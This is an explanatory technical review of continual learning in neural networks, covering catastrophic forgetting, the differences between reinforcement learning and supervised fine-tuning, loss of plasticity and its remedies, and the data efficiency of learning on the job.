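The penalty fails here because it treats each weight separately. A's loss depends only on the sum of the weights, so a fall in w₂ can cancel a rise in w₁, but the penalty still grows with each change. A version with an importance value for every pair of weights would reach (3, −1), but a model with a billion weights has about 500 million billion such pairs. Practical versions keep one number per weight, at some loss of accuracy.

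### What scale and pretraining changed

Before 2025, much of the research asked whether larger networks would forget less without any of these remedies. One reason to expect this is that two random directions are usually closer to perpendicular in higher dimensions. Taheri, Ghosh and Mazumdar (2026), in *On the Theory of Continual Learning with Gradient Descent for Neural Networks*, recount how the evidence changed. In 2022, Mirzadeh and colleagues reported that widening a network always reduced forgetting. A year later, Wenger and colleagues reported that the benefit disappeared with long enough training on each task. Graldi and colleagues proposed in 2024 that width helps only when the weights stay close to their starting values, so that the network's internal features hardly change.

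*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) cites several studies of pretraining, published from 2021 to 2024, and concludes that larger models and more pretraining data made forgetting milder but did not eliminate it. This partly supports Lampinen's view that researchers had overestimated the problem.

Increasing a model's size may improve stability more reliably than plasticity. Kim and colleagues trained language models of up to 8 billion weights on one task after another with no protection against forgetting. Within each model family, larger models kept their internal representations of old tasks better, but the improvement in learning new tasks was less consistent.

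### When plain gradient descent barely forgets

Taheri and colleagues proved in a 2026 ICML paper that, under certain conditions, ordinary gradient descent forgets almost nothing, even without replay or any penalty.

They studied a network with one hidden layer that learns several classification tasks in turn. In each task, the examples form four clusters, and clusters on opposite sides of the centre belong to the same class, so no straight line can separate the classes. The cluster centres for different tasks are at right angles to one another. Leaving out constants and slowly growing factors, the rise in an earlier task's training loss is at most about

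ηT√K/(d√n) + ηT√K/(d² × log factors) + η²T²K²/√m

where K is the number of tasks, T is the number of steps on each, d is the number of inputs, n is the number of examples per later task, and m is the number of hidden units. More examples shrink the first term and more hidden units shrink the last, so neither is enough alone. The middle term depends on neither, and it is small only because the proof assumes little noise in the inputs.

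Surprisingly, extra data for a later task reduce forgetting of an earlier one, even though the tasks are unrelated. The interference rule helps explain this: the gradients of unrelated tasks should be at right angles on average, but a gradient computed from a few noisy examples will overlap with the old task's gradient by chance. With more examples, this overlap averages out. The effect also appeared with real images when Taheri and colleagues trained networks to tell handwritten zeros from ones, using 50 images, and then twos from threes. The more images they used for the second task, the less the networks generally forgot of the first.

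The proof requires an extremely wide network, with a number of hidden units proportional to d⁸K⁴, where d is the number of inputs and K is the number of tasks. Ten inputs and three tasks would require about 8 billion units, ignoring constants. The experiments showed similar trends with 100 to 10,000 units, but going from 1,000 to 10,000 hardly helped. Longer training on each of six tasks also made the model forget more of the first one, which is more worrying for lifelong learning. The proof also requires the weights to stay near their starting values, but networks don't learn new features that way.

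Taheri and colleagues also explain why the penalty in the two-weight example was so disappointing. It stopped the weights at (2, 1), halfway along the path that unprotected training takes from (1, 1) to (3, 1). They prove that in a very wide network, a penalty that treats all weights alike has the same effect as a smaller learning rate:

effective η = η × (1 − (1 − ηλ)ᵀ)/(ηλT)

If ηλ is 0.01, the effective learning rate is 63% of the original with 100 steps per task and 10% with 1,000. Such a penalty makes the model learn less of the new task but does not move it towards a joint solution. Penalties that vary between weights, or that are applied to networks whose features change, may do better.

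### Staying close to the starting model

Real tasks usually have many right answers, and the choice of answers to train on affects how much a model forgets. Shenfeld and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning on supplied answers with reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts. They trained a language model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, chemistry questions or software tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. For each method, they trained dozens of models with different settings to compare forgetting at the same level of skill on the new task.

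Reinforcement learning left the older abilities nearly unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar scores on the new tasks but weakened the older abilities much more, most of all when the new task was mathematics. Both methods use gradient descent, so the difference must come from what the models trained on.

Shenfeld and colleagues found that the best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the starting model and the trained one, measured on the new task. KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

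KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log(p(y)/q(y))

Suppose a model answers a question with X 60% of the time, Y 20% and Z 20%, and that X and Y are both right. Reinforcement learning could make the model always right by dropping Z and keeping X and Y in proportion, at 75% and 25%. The divergence of the new probabilities from the old is then about 0.22. Supervised training on a dataset where the answer is always Y would also make the model always right, but the divergence would be much larger, at 1.61.

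Their most detailed test used a small network that had learned to recognise clothes and to say whether a handwritten digit was odd or even. Any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even image. They then trained the network on the digits alone and measured what it forgot about clothes. KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, whichever method they used. The size of the weight changes accounted for only 34% to 58%, depending on the measure, which suggests that penalising weight changes may not reliably prevent forgetting. In the language models, KL divergence accounted for 71% of the variation.

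Because the network was small, Shenfeld and colleagues could also test the cause directly. They worked out which correct answers would change the network's outputs least and used them for supervised fine-tuning. The network then forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning. This is strong evidence that limiting forgetting does not require reinforcement learning itself. Reinforcement learning protects old abilities because it is on-policy, meaning it trains on the current model's own outputs, which are already fairly likely.

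The paper also proves that, in a simplified setting, this kind of training ends at the perfect solution closest to the starting model. The proof uses the KL divergence in the opposite direction from the one that best predicted forgetting, but in the small network that direction predicted forgetting almost as well, at 93%. More importantly, the paper does not explain why a large change on the new task should damage unrelated abilities.

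### Reinforcement learning on five tasks in a row

Lai and colleagues got even more encouraging results in 2025, when they trained a vision-language model, which works with both pictures and text, on seven sets of questions in turn. According to *Continual Learning with RL for LLMs*, reinforcement learning without replay did about as well as training on all seven sets at once.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, suspected that the tests were too easy. Lai and colleagues had used datasets two to seven years older than the model, so similar material may have been in its pretraining data. Luo and colleagues built a new benchmark, MRCL, from five datasets released between May and October 2025. They cover medical images, navigation, mathematics, visual puzzles and financial charts. The table gives average accuracy for a model with 4 billion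 weights:

| Training method | Just after learning each task | After all five tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 62.8% | 40.3% |
| GRPO, a standard form of reinforcement learning | 59.3% | 48.5% |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 58.7% | 52.2% |
| GSPO, a newer form | 70.1% | 55.9% |
| CPO, Luo and colleagues' method | 69.7% | 67.3% |

Reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning here too, but it still caused a lot. After GRPO training, the model scored 15% on navigation, below the 21% it had scored before any training.

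Luo and colleagues blame the place where the usual KL penalty applies. It limits how far the model's outputs change on the current task, but forgetting is a change in its outputs on earlier tasks. They prove that the drop in reward on an old task is at most

B√(HD/2)

where B is the range of possible rewards, H is the maximum length of an answer in tokens, and D is the average KL divergence per token on the old task. The guarantee is weak for long answers. With rewards between 0 and 1 and answers of up to 1,000 tokens, limiting the drop to 0.1 requires D to be no more than 0.00002.

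This contradicts *RL's Razor* less than it seems to. Luo and colleagues describe that paper as partly crediting the KL penalty for limiting forgetting, but Shenfeld and colleagues trained without one and credited on-policy data. The two studies also measured different things. A small change on one new task may be a good sign that other abilities have survived, yet be a poor guide to what remains after five unrelated tasks. Luo and colleagues accept that KL on the current task can be a good proxy for forgetting when the old and new tasks are similar enough. They also understate the penalty's value on the 4-billion-weight model, where it raised final accuracy by almost four points, although they found no consistent gain across the three model sizes.

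Their own method, CPO, is a simpler relative of elastic weight consolidation. After each task, it marks the weights that changed most during training and penalises later changes to them. The penalty is proportional to the size of the change, not to its square. A squared penalty allows thousands of tiny changes because the square of a tiny change is almost zero. Final accuracy was only 57.4% with a squared penalty, and 56.2% when the protected weights were chosen at random.

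CPO is the best evidence here that protecting individual weights can work in a large model, despite the failure in the two-weight example. The model's average score on a separate set of general tests rose from 59.5% before training to 64.3% afterwards. But its accuracy on one of those tests, about real-world scenes, fell from 68% to 49%.

### Collision and erosion

Ren and colleagues offer an explanation for why on-policy training helps and why it may not be enough. They distinguish two ways negative interference can build up in a language model.

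A collision is a large amount of damage from one or a few updates. It happens when the model is confident of one token and the training data insist on another. They measure the force of an update by its "energy":

E = 1 − 2p(y) + Σp²

Here p(y) is the probability the model gave to the token in the training data, and the sum is over the squared probabilities of all possible tokens. If the model gives that token 1% and another token 95%, E is about 1.88, close to the maximum of 2. If it gives the token 1% and spreads the rest thinly over thousands of others, E is about 0.98. The correct token has the same probability in both cases, but only in the first case does training also have to undo a confident prediction of a different token.

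High-energy updates are common when a model imitates someone else's answers and rare when it trains on its own answers. This difference is part of the mechanism missing from *RL's Razor*. Ren and colleagues tested this explanation by skipping every update with an energy above 1.5 or 1.8. The models kept more of their general abilities, and their scores on the new task, school mathematics, changed by at most 2.6 points. A limit of 1.0 stopped much of the learning.

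Erosion is the slow build-up of many weak conflicts. For example, a model might answer multiple-choice questions with a single letter, A to D, and then be trained on mathematics, which rewards it for beginning with a phrase such as "To solve this". Each update does little harm, but together the updates shift probability away from the letters. Skipping high-energy updates barely helped, because none of the harmful updates stood out.

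Changing the format of the training answers worked better. The models became much worse at following instructions when the mathematics training used the same response format as the behaviour the researchers wanted to keep. With a different format, they largely kept that behaviour and still learned the mathematics. However, this method moves the interference into another format instead of removing it, and it requires knowing in advance which behaviour to protect. The tests also used fairly small models, and the theory is an approximation for single training steps.

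### Hundreds of small updates

Erosion may be the larger problem for a model that keeps learning from its daily work. According to Charlie O'Neill, the head of model training at Baseten, a model starts to lose general abilities it learned earlier after hundreds of small updates for a single company or task. The Chinese journalist 张 reports his account in *我们距离RSI还有多远？*. O'Neill discussed the problem with John Schulman of Thinking Machines and Beren Millidge of Zyphra in a September 2026 interview by Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*.

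O'Neill said that this happens with supervised fine-tuning and also with on-policy distillation, in which the model writes its own answers and a teacher model corrects them token by token. This counts against the idea that on-policy data are enough to prevent it. A possible explanation is that each update keeps the model close to its previous version but not to the version from hundreds of updates earlier. If each update removed 0.1% of what remained of an old ability, 300 updates would remove about 26%, but testing the model before and after any one update would probably not reveal the loss. The teacher's corrections may also change the model's behavior more than a simple reward for right answers would.

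According to O'Neill, reinforcement learning kept more of the general abilities because it changes the weights very little, but for the same reason it adds little new knowledge. Shenfeld and colleagues give a reason to be careful with this explanation of why the abilities were kept. Other researchers had found that reinforcement learning leaves most weights exactly unchanged, but Shenfeld and colleagues traced this to a number format that rounds away tiny changes. In a more precise format, the models performed identically and the changes were no longer sparse.

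O'Neill's report is a practitioner's observation without published figures, so it does not show how fast the loss builds up or how much replay would slow it. But it describes the situation that matters most for learning on the job, which the experiments with two to seven tasks do not reach. Cursor avoids some of the danger by testing its coding model every five hours and discarding any new version that does not improve, but a company can only do this for abilities it tests. In Baseten's essay from February, O'Neill and Harry Partridge argued that the drawbacks of continual learning grow with a model's generality. Interference is one reason to expect this, because each update can damage more abilities in a model that has more of them.

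### Lost knowledge and lost access

A fall in test scores can also exaggerate forgetting. Kim and colleagues recovered much of what their models seemed to have lost by retraining only the final layer, though the amount depended on the tasks. After training without protection against forgetting, this recovered almost everything on one dataset about relations between people and organisations, but left the models about 44 points short on another dataset of relations. These figures are on the high side because the researchers could retrain the final layer on each task's training data before testing that task. Retraining the layer only once, on about one stored example per category, is more practical, and it raised the accuracy of a model with a billion weights by an average of 24 points.

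These results suggest that replay may need only a few old examples to restore access to a lot of knowledge. They also complicate the case for adapters. On a set of banking questions, training with adapters looked as disastrous as training the whole model when judged by the models' answers alone. Adapter training disturbed the internal representations about half as much, but it also improved them less than half as much for new tasks.

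Test scores can also understate forgetting. *Hidden Forgetting in Continual Multimodal Learning* (2026) reports that models trained on a sequence of tasks can keep giving the right answers while the evidence they rely on changes. A model that has stopped using the relevant part of its input may keep its score on a familiar test but fail when the question changes slightly.

### Why stored memories go out of date

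Millidge makes a more general argument, which he calls mostly speculation, that stored memories go out of date whenever later learning changes the features they point to, even if nothing has overwritten them. The argument applies to any system, trained by gradients or not, in which one part stores or sends representations that another part keeps revising.

He thinks it explains some oddities of human memory. People may remember a childhood friend with the friend's present face, because the memory contains a pointer to "my friend" and the brain fills in the current version. A musician who returns to an instrument after years plays badly at first and then improves quickly, perhaps because the skill is still there but the brain has changed how it represents the movements. Similarly, adjusting the final layer of Kim and colleagues' models was often enough to restore old abilities.

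A system could refresh every memory each time its features change, but this takes more computation as memories accumulate, and a long-term store is useful largely because its contents don't need constant updating. Software that searches documents by meaning already has this problem. It stores each document as a list of numbers computed by a neural network, and engineers usually have to recompute every list when the network changes.

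The alternative is to keep the connection between the parts fixed, or let it change much more slowly than the parts do. Millidge's example is language, which lets two people communicate although each brain represents the world in its own changing way. The written notes that AI agents keep have the same advantage. A new version of a model can still read them even if every weight has changed, whereas a stored key-value cache is generally useful only to the version that produced it.

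## Do networks lose the ability to learn as training goes on?

Loss of plasticity is separate from forgetting, since a network can keep its old knowledge and still become slower to learn. Researchers detect it by measuring how well the network learns its next task. Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks*, say a network has lost plasticity if it can no longer reduce its loss as effectively as a network with fresh random weights.

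### Two thousand image tasks and a walking robot

Psychologists noticed the effect around 2000, but the best-known experiments came from Sutton's group at the University of Alberta. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) used ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories. Each task was to tell two categories apart, such as cats and houses. The network made 250 passes through 1,200 training pictures, was tested on 200 new ones, and then moved on to another pair. The tasks don't get harder and a pair rarely comes up twice, so falling scores mean the network is getting worse at learning.

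Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues reported in *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, that accuracy with ordinary backpropagation fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th. A linear network, which can only add up weighted pixel values, also scores about 77%, and guessing would score 50%.

Another experiment separated the problem from forgetting more directly by continuing to train the network on every kind of object it had seen. The 18-layer network learned to recognise five kinds, then ten, and so on up to 100. With up to 40 kinds, it did better than a network trained from scratch on the same pictures, so its earlier learning helped. By 100 kinds, its accuracy was 5% lower than the fresh network's.

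The group also trained a simulated ant-like robot to walk, using a standard form of reinforcement learning. Every 2 million steps they changed the friction of the floor, so the ant had to adapt its gait. It learned well until the first change and then did worse and worse. More surprisingly, the ant also failed when the friction stayed the same. It improved for about 3 million steps, then collapsed, and after 20 million steps it was failing in every attempt. Researchers usually stop such experiments at around 3 million steps, which may be why few had seen the collapse. Forgetting also played a part, since the ant lost a good gait before it proved unable to learn one again.

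### What goes wrong inside the network

The most visible change in these networks was that units stopped working. A common type of unit, the ReLU, adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. If the total is negative for every example, the output is always zero. The gradient for the unit's incoming weights is then zero too, so gradient descent on those weights can't make the unit active again. In a sequence of 800 digit-recognition tasks, each with the pixels scrambled differently, up to a quarter of the units stopped working in this way.

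The weights also grew, and large weights often go with slow learning. *SingularClip* (2026) describes one reason for this in networks with normalisation layers. These layers rescale the values passing through the network, so doubling all the weights just before such a layer leaves the output unchanged but halves the gradient. A step of plain gradient descent is then half as large, on weights that are twice as large, so the relative change is a quarter of what it was.

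Meanwhile the units became more alike. A layer whose units all respond in much the same way has few independent features to offer a new task. Researchers measure this with the effective rank:

effective rank = exp(−Σ pₖ log pₖ)

Here pₖ is the strength of the layer's activity along its kth independent direction, as a share of the total. If four directions have equal shares, the effective rank is 4. If one has 97% and the other three have 1% each, the effective rank is about 1.2, even though the layer has the same number of units.

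These three changes don't fully explain the loss of plasticity. Dropout, a common technique that switches off random units during training, made the loss worse without worsening any of the three measures. Lyle and colleagues found several independent causes, so a remedy for one can leave the others in place. For instance, some units still pass gradients but have become almost linear, which reduces the range of functions the network can compute. Networks that had learned to output large numbers were also slower to learn new targets afterwards, even though their first task had never changed.

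Nakatsuka and Kubo (2026), in *Asymmetric Activations Keep Sinking Preactivations*, propose an explanation for why units stop activating. By the end of a task, the output layer relies heavily on the units that are active for the current answers. When the answers change, those confident predictions become wrong, and the gradient pushes down the inputs of the active units. This repeats with each new task, and for ReLU units nothing in the process raises those inputs again.

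They also tested the cause directly by replacing the slopes that determine how much gradient each unit passes back, while leaving the network's outputs unchanged. Giving early slopes to a network that had become worse at learning raised its accuracy on the next task by 21 to 76 points, and giving late slopes to a fresh network lowered it by 6 to 68 points. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, though it comes from small image networks. In a small language model, the interventions that worked targeted the shared embeddings or output layer, which the theory doesn't cover.

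### Continual backpropagation, step by step

If fresh random weights make a network good at learning, one remedy is to keep adding some. Continual backpropagation makes an ordinary gradient step and then does a little maintenance on each hidden layer. It starts by updating a score for every unit's usefulness:

u ← 0.99u + 0.01 × |h| × Σ|w|

Here h is the unit's output, and the sum is over the sizes of its outgoing weights. A unit that outputs 0.5 through weights with a total size of 2 contributes 1 at this step. A dead unit contributes nothing, so its score shrinks by 1% with every update.

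The algorithm then finds the unit with the lowest score, excluding new units because they start at zero and would otherwise be removed first. New units were protected for 100 updates in the ImageNet test and 1,000 in the test with 100 kinds of object.

Finally, the algorithm resets a tiny share of the unprotected units. In that second test, the share was 0.00001 per update, or about one reset every 200 updates in a layer of 512 units. The algorithm gives each chosen unit new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so the new random weights do not disturb what the network already computes.

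Gradient descent then trains the new unit along with the rest of the network. At first only the unit's outgoing weights can change, because the gradient for its incoming weights passes back through the outgoing ones, which start at zero. Once these are no longer zero, the incoming weights start to change too. Sutton calls the method "generate and test", with the random resets as the generator and backpropagation as the tester.

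On the 5,000th ImageNet task, the network reached its best accuracy in ten passes through the data, while a fresh network took about 125. In the test with 100 kinds of object, the loss of plasticity disappeared. The walking robot also needed a small penalty on large weights, because without it the results depended too much on the exact settings.

But the results don't support the conclusion in the paper's abstract that only algorithms that keep injecting diversity can maintain plasticity indefinitely. L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights, adds no randomness, yet the ImageNet network trained with it was still improving after 5,000 tasks. The penalty was less successful on the scrambled digits and on one of the other simulated robots. Random resets were therefore more reliable in these experiments, but the results don't prove that gradient descent needs randomness.

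Later work has tried to make resets less disruptive or avoid them. *Calibrated Partial Resets* (2026) reports that fully resetting a unit causes abrupt changes and gradient spikes, so it moves less useful units only part of the way back towards their starting weights. *Load Balancing Neurons* (2026) tries to make resets unnecessary by shifting the inputs of units so that they stay active.

### Eight languages and a Vietnamese test

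The Alberta networks were small and the tasks artificial, so it was unclear whether the results mattered for language models. Hernandez-Garcia, one of the Alberta group, studied this question with Tomas Figliolia and Beren Millidge at Zyphra in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (June 2026). They trained eight transformers with 5 million to 314 million weights, not counting the table that turns tokens into numbers.

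The researchers trained each model on 5 billion tokens of English, then on the same amount each of Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian, and then started again with fresh English text. The longest runs went through this cycle 48 times, for a total of about 1.9 trillion tokens. After each cycle, the researchers copied the model, trained the copy on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, and then discarded it. The main model was never trained on Vietnamese, so the language was new to each copy.

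They measured how fast each copy learned by the area A under its loss curve. A smaller area means that the loss fell sooner. The result after cycle k is the change since the first cycle:

change = 100 × (Aₖ/A₁ − 1)%

All but the smallest models at first got better at learning Vietnamese, because the other languages helped. The 314-million-weight model improved by more than 1.5%. Then the curves turned upwards for every model. To find the turning point more precisely, the researchers added tests within cycles and smoothed the results. The last column below divides the tokens read by that point by the number of weights:

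| Weights | Tasks before learning got worse | Tokens read | Tokens per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 6 | 30 billion | 6,100 |
| 12 million | 6 | 30 billion | 2,500 |
| 27 million | 16 | 80 billion | 2,900 |
| 39 million | 18 | 90 billion | 2,300 |
| 53 million | 54 | 270 billion | 5,000 |
| 83 million | 54 | 270 billion | 3,200 |
| 106 million | 62 | 310 billion | 2,900 |
| 314 million | 118 | 590 billion | 1,900 |

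The researchers fitted a power law to these results, with T for the number of tasks and P for the number of weights:

T = 0.000013 × P^0.83

Doubling the size of a model therefore delays the turning point by a factor of about 1.8. They conclude that scale brings diminishing returns and can't solve the problem alone. The table clearly shows the delay, but the diminishing returns are less certain. The exponent has a standard error of 0.10 and is less than two standard errors below 1, the value at which the delay would grow in proportion to size. Tokens per weight also don't decline steadily.

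Three of the models, with 5, 12 and 27 million weights, were also trained on a constant mixture of all eight languages. They also eventually became worse at learning Vietnamese. This is probably the study's most important result, because ordinary pretraining also uses a fixed mixture. Switching between languages seemed to speed up the decline. The 27-million-weight model had fallen back to its first-cycle result after 320 billion tokens when the languages took turns, and after 475 billion when they were mixed.

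None of the usual explanations matched the timing of the decline. In the 53-million-weight model, more than 95% of the units in one layer were nearly inactive, yet the 12-million-weight model kept getting worse without a similar rise in inactive units. In the 106-million-weight model, the average weight shrank for twelve cycles while learning deteriorated. Some attention heads, which determine how much each earlier token counts, came to spread their attention almost evenly or fix it on a few tokens, but these changes didn't reliably track the decline either. The researchers also restarted the optimiser, the program that turns gradients into steps, for every task, so outdated optimiser statistics can't be the cause.

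### From millions of weights to a trillion

The power law suggests that today's largest models are trained on too few tokens to reach the turning point, but that extrapolation goes far beyond the data and is unreliable. For a model with a trillion weights, more than 3,000 times the size of the largest one tested, the law puts the turning point at about 540 trillion tokens, whereas the K2-Horizon models described earlier were pretrained on about 22 trillion. Changing the exponent alone by one standard error multiplies or divides the estimate by nearly three. The largest models also often have a different design, in which each token uses only some of the weights.

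Some evidence from moderately larger models supports the formula. Springer and colleagues found in 2025 that models with a billion weights became harder to fine-tune if pretraining went beyond 2 trillion tokens, close to the formula's prediction of 1.8 trillion. They found no consistent effect in models with 7 billion weights after 2 trillion tokens, which is consistent with the formula's prediction of about 9 trillion for that size. But their models trained on a fixed mixture of data, while the formula comes from models that switched languages.

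The turning point is also a mild failure. The model stops getting better at learning Vietnamese, but it may still learn faster than it did at the start. The 27-million-weight model passed its turning point after 80 billion tokens but took four times as long to lose everything it had gained. The researchers describe the effect as relatively small, and they had to choose which languages to test afterward so that differences between languages would not hide it.

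On the other hand, narrow training may do damage much sooner. Ren and colleagues continued training pretrained language models on medical research papers. Over about 100 million tokens, the models became slower to learn school mathematics, programming and general question answering, but no slower to learn more medicine. The study links this to the output layer, which every learning signal must cross on its way back into the network. It measures how much gets through:

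R = average of ‖Wᵀg‖²/‖g‖²

The error signal for a token is g, and W holds the weights of the output layer. During the medical training, R fell for the other subjects and stayed roughly steady for medicine. Restoring the original output layer before teaching a new subject brought back part of the models' ability to learn, and it helped more where R had fallen further.

For a model that learns on the job, this result is more worrying than the power law. Such a model would train on one company's work, not on eight languages in rotation, and the number of tokens and weights would be of little use in predicting how soon it began to lose its ability to learn. The study doesn't show how severe the slowdown would become over years of such work. It does suggest that part of the damage is in one place, the output layer, which makes it easier to repair, though restoring an old output layer may discard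 some of what the model has learned since.

### Normalisation, weight decay and gradual change

Much of the early concern about lost learning ability came from networks without the protections that language models now have. Lyle and colleagues found that combining two common techniques, layer normalisation and weight decay, kept networks able to learn on a range of artificial tasks and also helped in Atari games. Layer normalisation adjusts the inputs to a layer's units so that they average zero, which makes it harder for all the inputs to become negative. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step, which counters the weight growth that slows learning in normalised networks.

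The combination may also explain why the Alberta group found that normalisation made matters worse. They tested a different form of normalisation, without weight decay. Their network did better at first and then declined more sharply, as one would expect if its weights kept growing and its effective steps kept shrinking.

The way weight decay is applied can also affect how many units stay in use. In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), about half the units in the first two blocks of a language model with 30 million weights ended up nearly unused when an L2 penalty passed through the Adam optimiser, which rescales the gradient for each weight. With AdamW, which shrinks the weights separately, fewer than 1% did.

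These protections help, but the Zyphra models already had layer normalisation, AdamW and a typical amount of weight decay, and still lost plasticity. Stronger weight decay might help more. The Zyphra paper cites Han and colleagues (2026), who found that more weight decay than usual can make a language model more plastic, even though it predicts its pretraining text slightly less well.

The other main objection is that the experiments change tasks too suddenly. In one common test, a network memorises random labels for a set of pictures, and then all the labels change at once. Such sudden changes are rare in ordinary life. Lyle and colleagues varied how many labels changed at a time while keeping the total number of changes the same. Changing 1% of the labels at a time did very little harm, but changing 10% was enough to cause a rapid decline.

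Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, found a similar contrast between abrupt and gradual change. A four-layer network's accuracy on random labels fell from perfect to chance after 50 abrupt changes. When the old labels faded into the new ones in steps of 2%, accuracy stayed close to perfect. In a small language model, mixing a growing share of the new task into the old one worked well. They also prove that gradient descent can follow a good solution as it moves, if each move is small enough and the solution keeps its basic shape.

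That four-layer network had layer normalisation, and adding an L2 penalty did not slow its collapse, so the combination of the two, which Lyle and colleagues recommend, may not be enough when changes are this abrupt. Making the change gradual isn't always possible either. Liu and Mou could blend two tasks because they had the data for both, but a model moved to a new employer has no control over how quickly its tasks change.

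Networks can lose the ability to learn even without abrupt task changes. The robot ant's performance collapsed on an unchanging floor, and the small Zyphra models declined on an unchanging mixture of languages. In another Alberta experiment, networks still got worse when one input changed at a time, though they had only five hidden units. Abrupt changes probably make the problem look more urgent than it is for a model trained on ordinary text.

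### Is forgetting "totally curable"?

Sutton described to Sequoia Capital a cure for forgetting that combines continual backpropagation with a separately learned step size for each weight. Most weights would have tiny step sizes, so a new example could not destroy the information stored in them.

The published evidence for the first part concerns plasticity. Dohare, Sutton and colleagues write that continual backpropagation "in its current form does not tackle the forgetting problem". Their tests could hardly have shown that it does, because the old tasks either rarely came back or stayed in the training data throughout.

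Continual backpropagation could make forgetting worse because it updates each unit's usefulness score using only current data. If a unit is essential for one task but silent during the next, its score falls to 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or less than 1%, of its earlier value after 500 updates, and the algorithm may reset it. The paper suggests using a longer-term score. *Load Balancing Neurons* mentions another measure, from Elsayed and Mahmood (2024), who score each weight by how much the loss would change without it. This takes more computation, and if the loss includes only current data, it can also miss weights that matter for earlier tasks.

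In the two-weight model from the discussion of interference, separate step sizes can protect A or let the model learn B, but not both. Both weights start at 1, which gives the correct output for A, 2 for the input (1, 1). B requires an output of 3 for the input (1, 0), so training on it never changes w₂, whatever its step size. A large step size for w₁ lets the model learn B but ruins A, while a tiny one preserves A but leaves B unlearned.

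A new unit could change this. Suppose a random reset produces a unit that outputs x₁ − x₂ when that is positive and zero otherwise. It outputs 1 for B and 0 for A. If the old weights hardly move, the new unit's outgoing weight can grow from 0 to 2, and the model then gives 3 for B and still gives 2 for A. So the two parts of Sutton's proposal could work together where neither would be enough alone. But the network needs a unit that responds to B and not to A, and the learned step sizes would have to reflect how much w₁ matters for A while the network trains only on B, much as the importance values do in elastic weight consolidation.

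Forgetting and loss of plasticity may still have a common cause. Zhu and Jin (2026), in *Why Do Neural Networks Forget*, trained four kinds of small network on sequences of image tasks and found that networks forgot more when their effective rank collapsed. They argue that a network with few free directions has to overwrite old features to learn new ones. If so, keeping units diverse would help with both problems. But this is a correlation, and training on one task after another could cause both changes. There is also evidence against a common cause, since the language models Kim and colleagues studied tended to lose more of their old representations when they gained more on new tasks.

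Sutton hopes to combine the two parts well in the next couple of years. A convincing test would be to train a large network this way on a long sequence of tasks, without keeping any of the old data, and then check how well it still does the first ones.

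## What a model should learn from experience, and from how little

A network that never forgot anything and never lost plasticity would still need enough data and a suitable objective. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Dwarkesh Patel suspects that these are the main difficulty. Architecture doesn't look like the bottleneck to him, because researchers already have several workable ways to store a long context more compactly. He takes forgetting seriously but expects a good objective to limit it by changing only what the task requires. He worries more that one job produces little data, while gradient updates need a great deal. It is also unclear what loss function should turn a week of work into a change to the weights.

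### How much less data people need

In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026), Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, or roughly 200 million by adulthood. Leading language models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. That is between 50,000 and a million times as much, so their sample efficiency, or how much they learn from each piece of data, is far lower.

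Amodei replies that pretraining partly does what evolution did for humans. Patel answers that the human genome holds about 3 gigabytes, while the weights of a leading model take up terabytes, so we cannot have inherited a trained network. He accepts that evolution may have produced good objectives and learning rules. Evolution also doesn't explain why a model that has finished pretraining still needs so much data to learn each new skill. A student might work through a textbook problem once or twice, but in GRPO, the standard form of reinforcement learning described earlier, the model attempts each task hundreds or thousands of times.

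Patel also argues that larger models would not close the gap. His argument uses a formula from DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study, which predicts a model's loss from its number of weights N and training tokens D:

L = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

E, A and B are constants. For a model that makes the best use of its computing budget, the term for weights is 0.28/0.34, or about 0.82, times the term for data. An infinitely large model would have no weights term, so its data term could be 1.82 times as large without raising the loss. It could then train on about 8.5 times fewer tokens (1.82^(1/0.28)). Patel rounds this to ten, which is far smaller than the gap of 50,000 or more. The formula describes ordinary pretraining, so the argument doesn't rule out a better way of training.

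Models learn from far less data in context than in training, and a single instruction is often enough. Patel compares how much storage each kind of learning uses. The key-value cache of Llama 3 70B grows by 320 kilobytes with every token, whereas its weights hold 0.075 bits per token of training data, about 35 million times less. This exaggerates the difference in learning, because a token carries at most about 17 bits of information, so most of those 320 kilobytes must be redundant. But training still has to compress its data much more than in-context learning does.

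Some jobs provide plenty of data to learn from. Baseten describes continually retraining a model that summarises documents as "engineering, not research", since thousands of new examples come in. An employee, by contrast, may hear an instruction once and have to follow it from then on.

Many experiences also can't be repeated. Patel thinks this is one reason AI has been slow to learn to use ordinary computer programs, even though software can easily check whether an order went through. A thousand agents can practise on identical copies of a software project, but Amazon would block a thousand agents practising on its checkout page. Developers can build imitation websites instead, but nobody can build a faithful copy of an election or a court case, and a real one may take months to produce a result.

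### Predicting the transcript

The simplest option would be for the developer to keep the pretraining objective and, at the end of the week, train the model to predict every token in the record of its work. Patel objects that people don't get better at a job by learning to recite each day word for word. The loss counts every token equally, so a long error message would affect the weights more than a colleague's one-sentence explanation of how to avoid the error.

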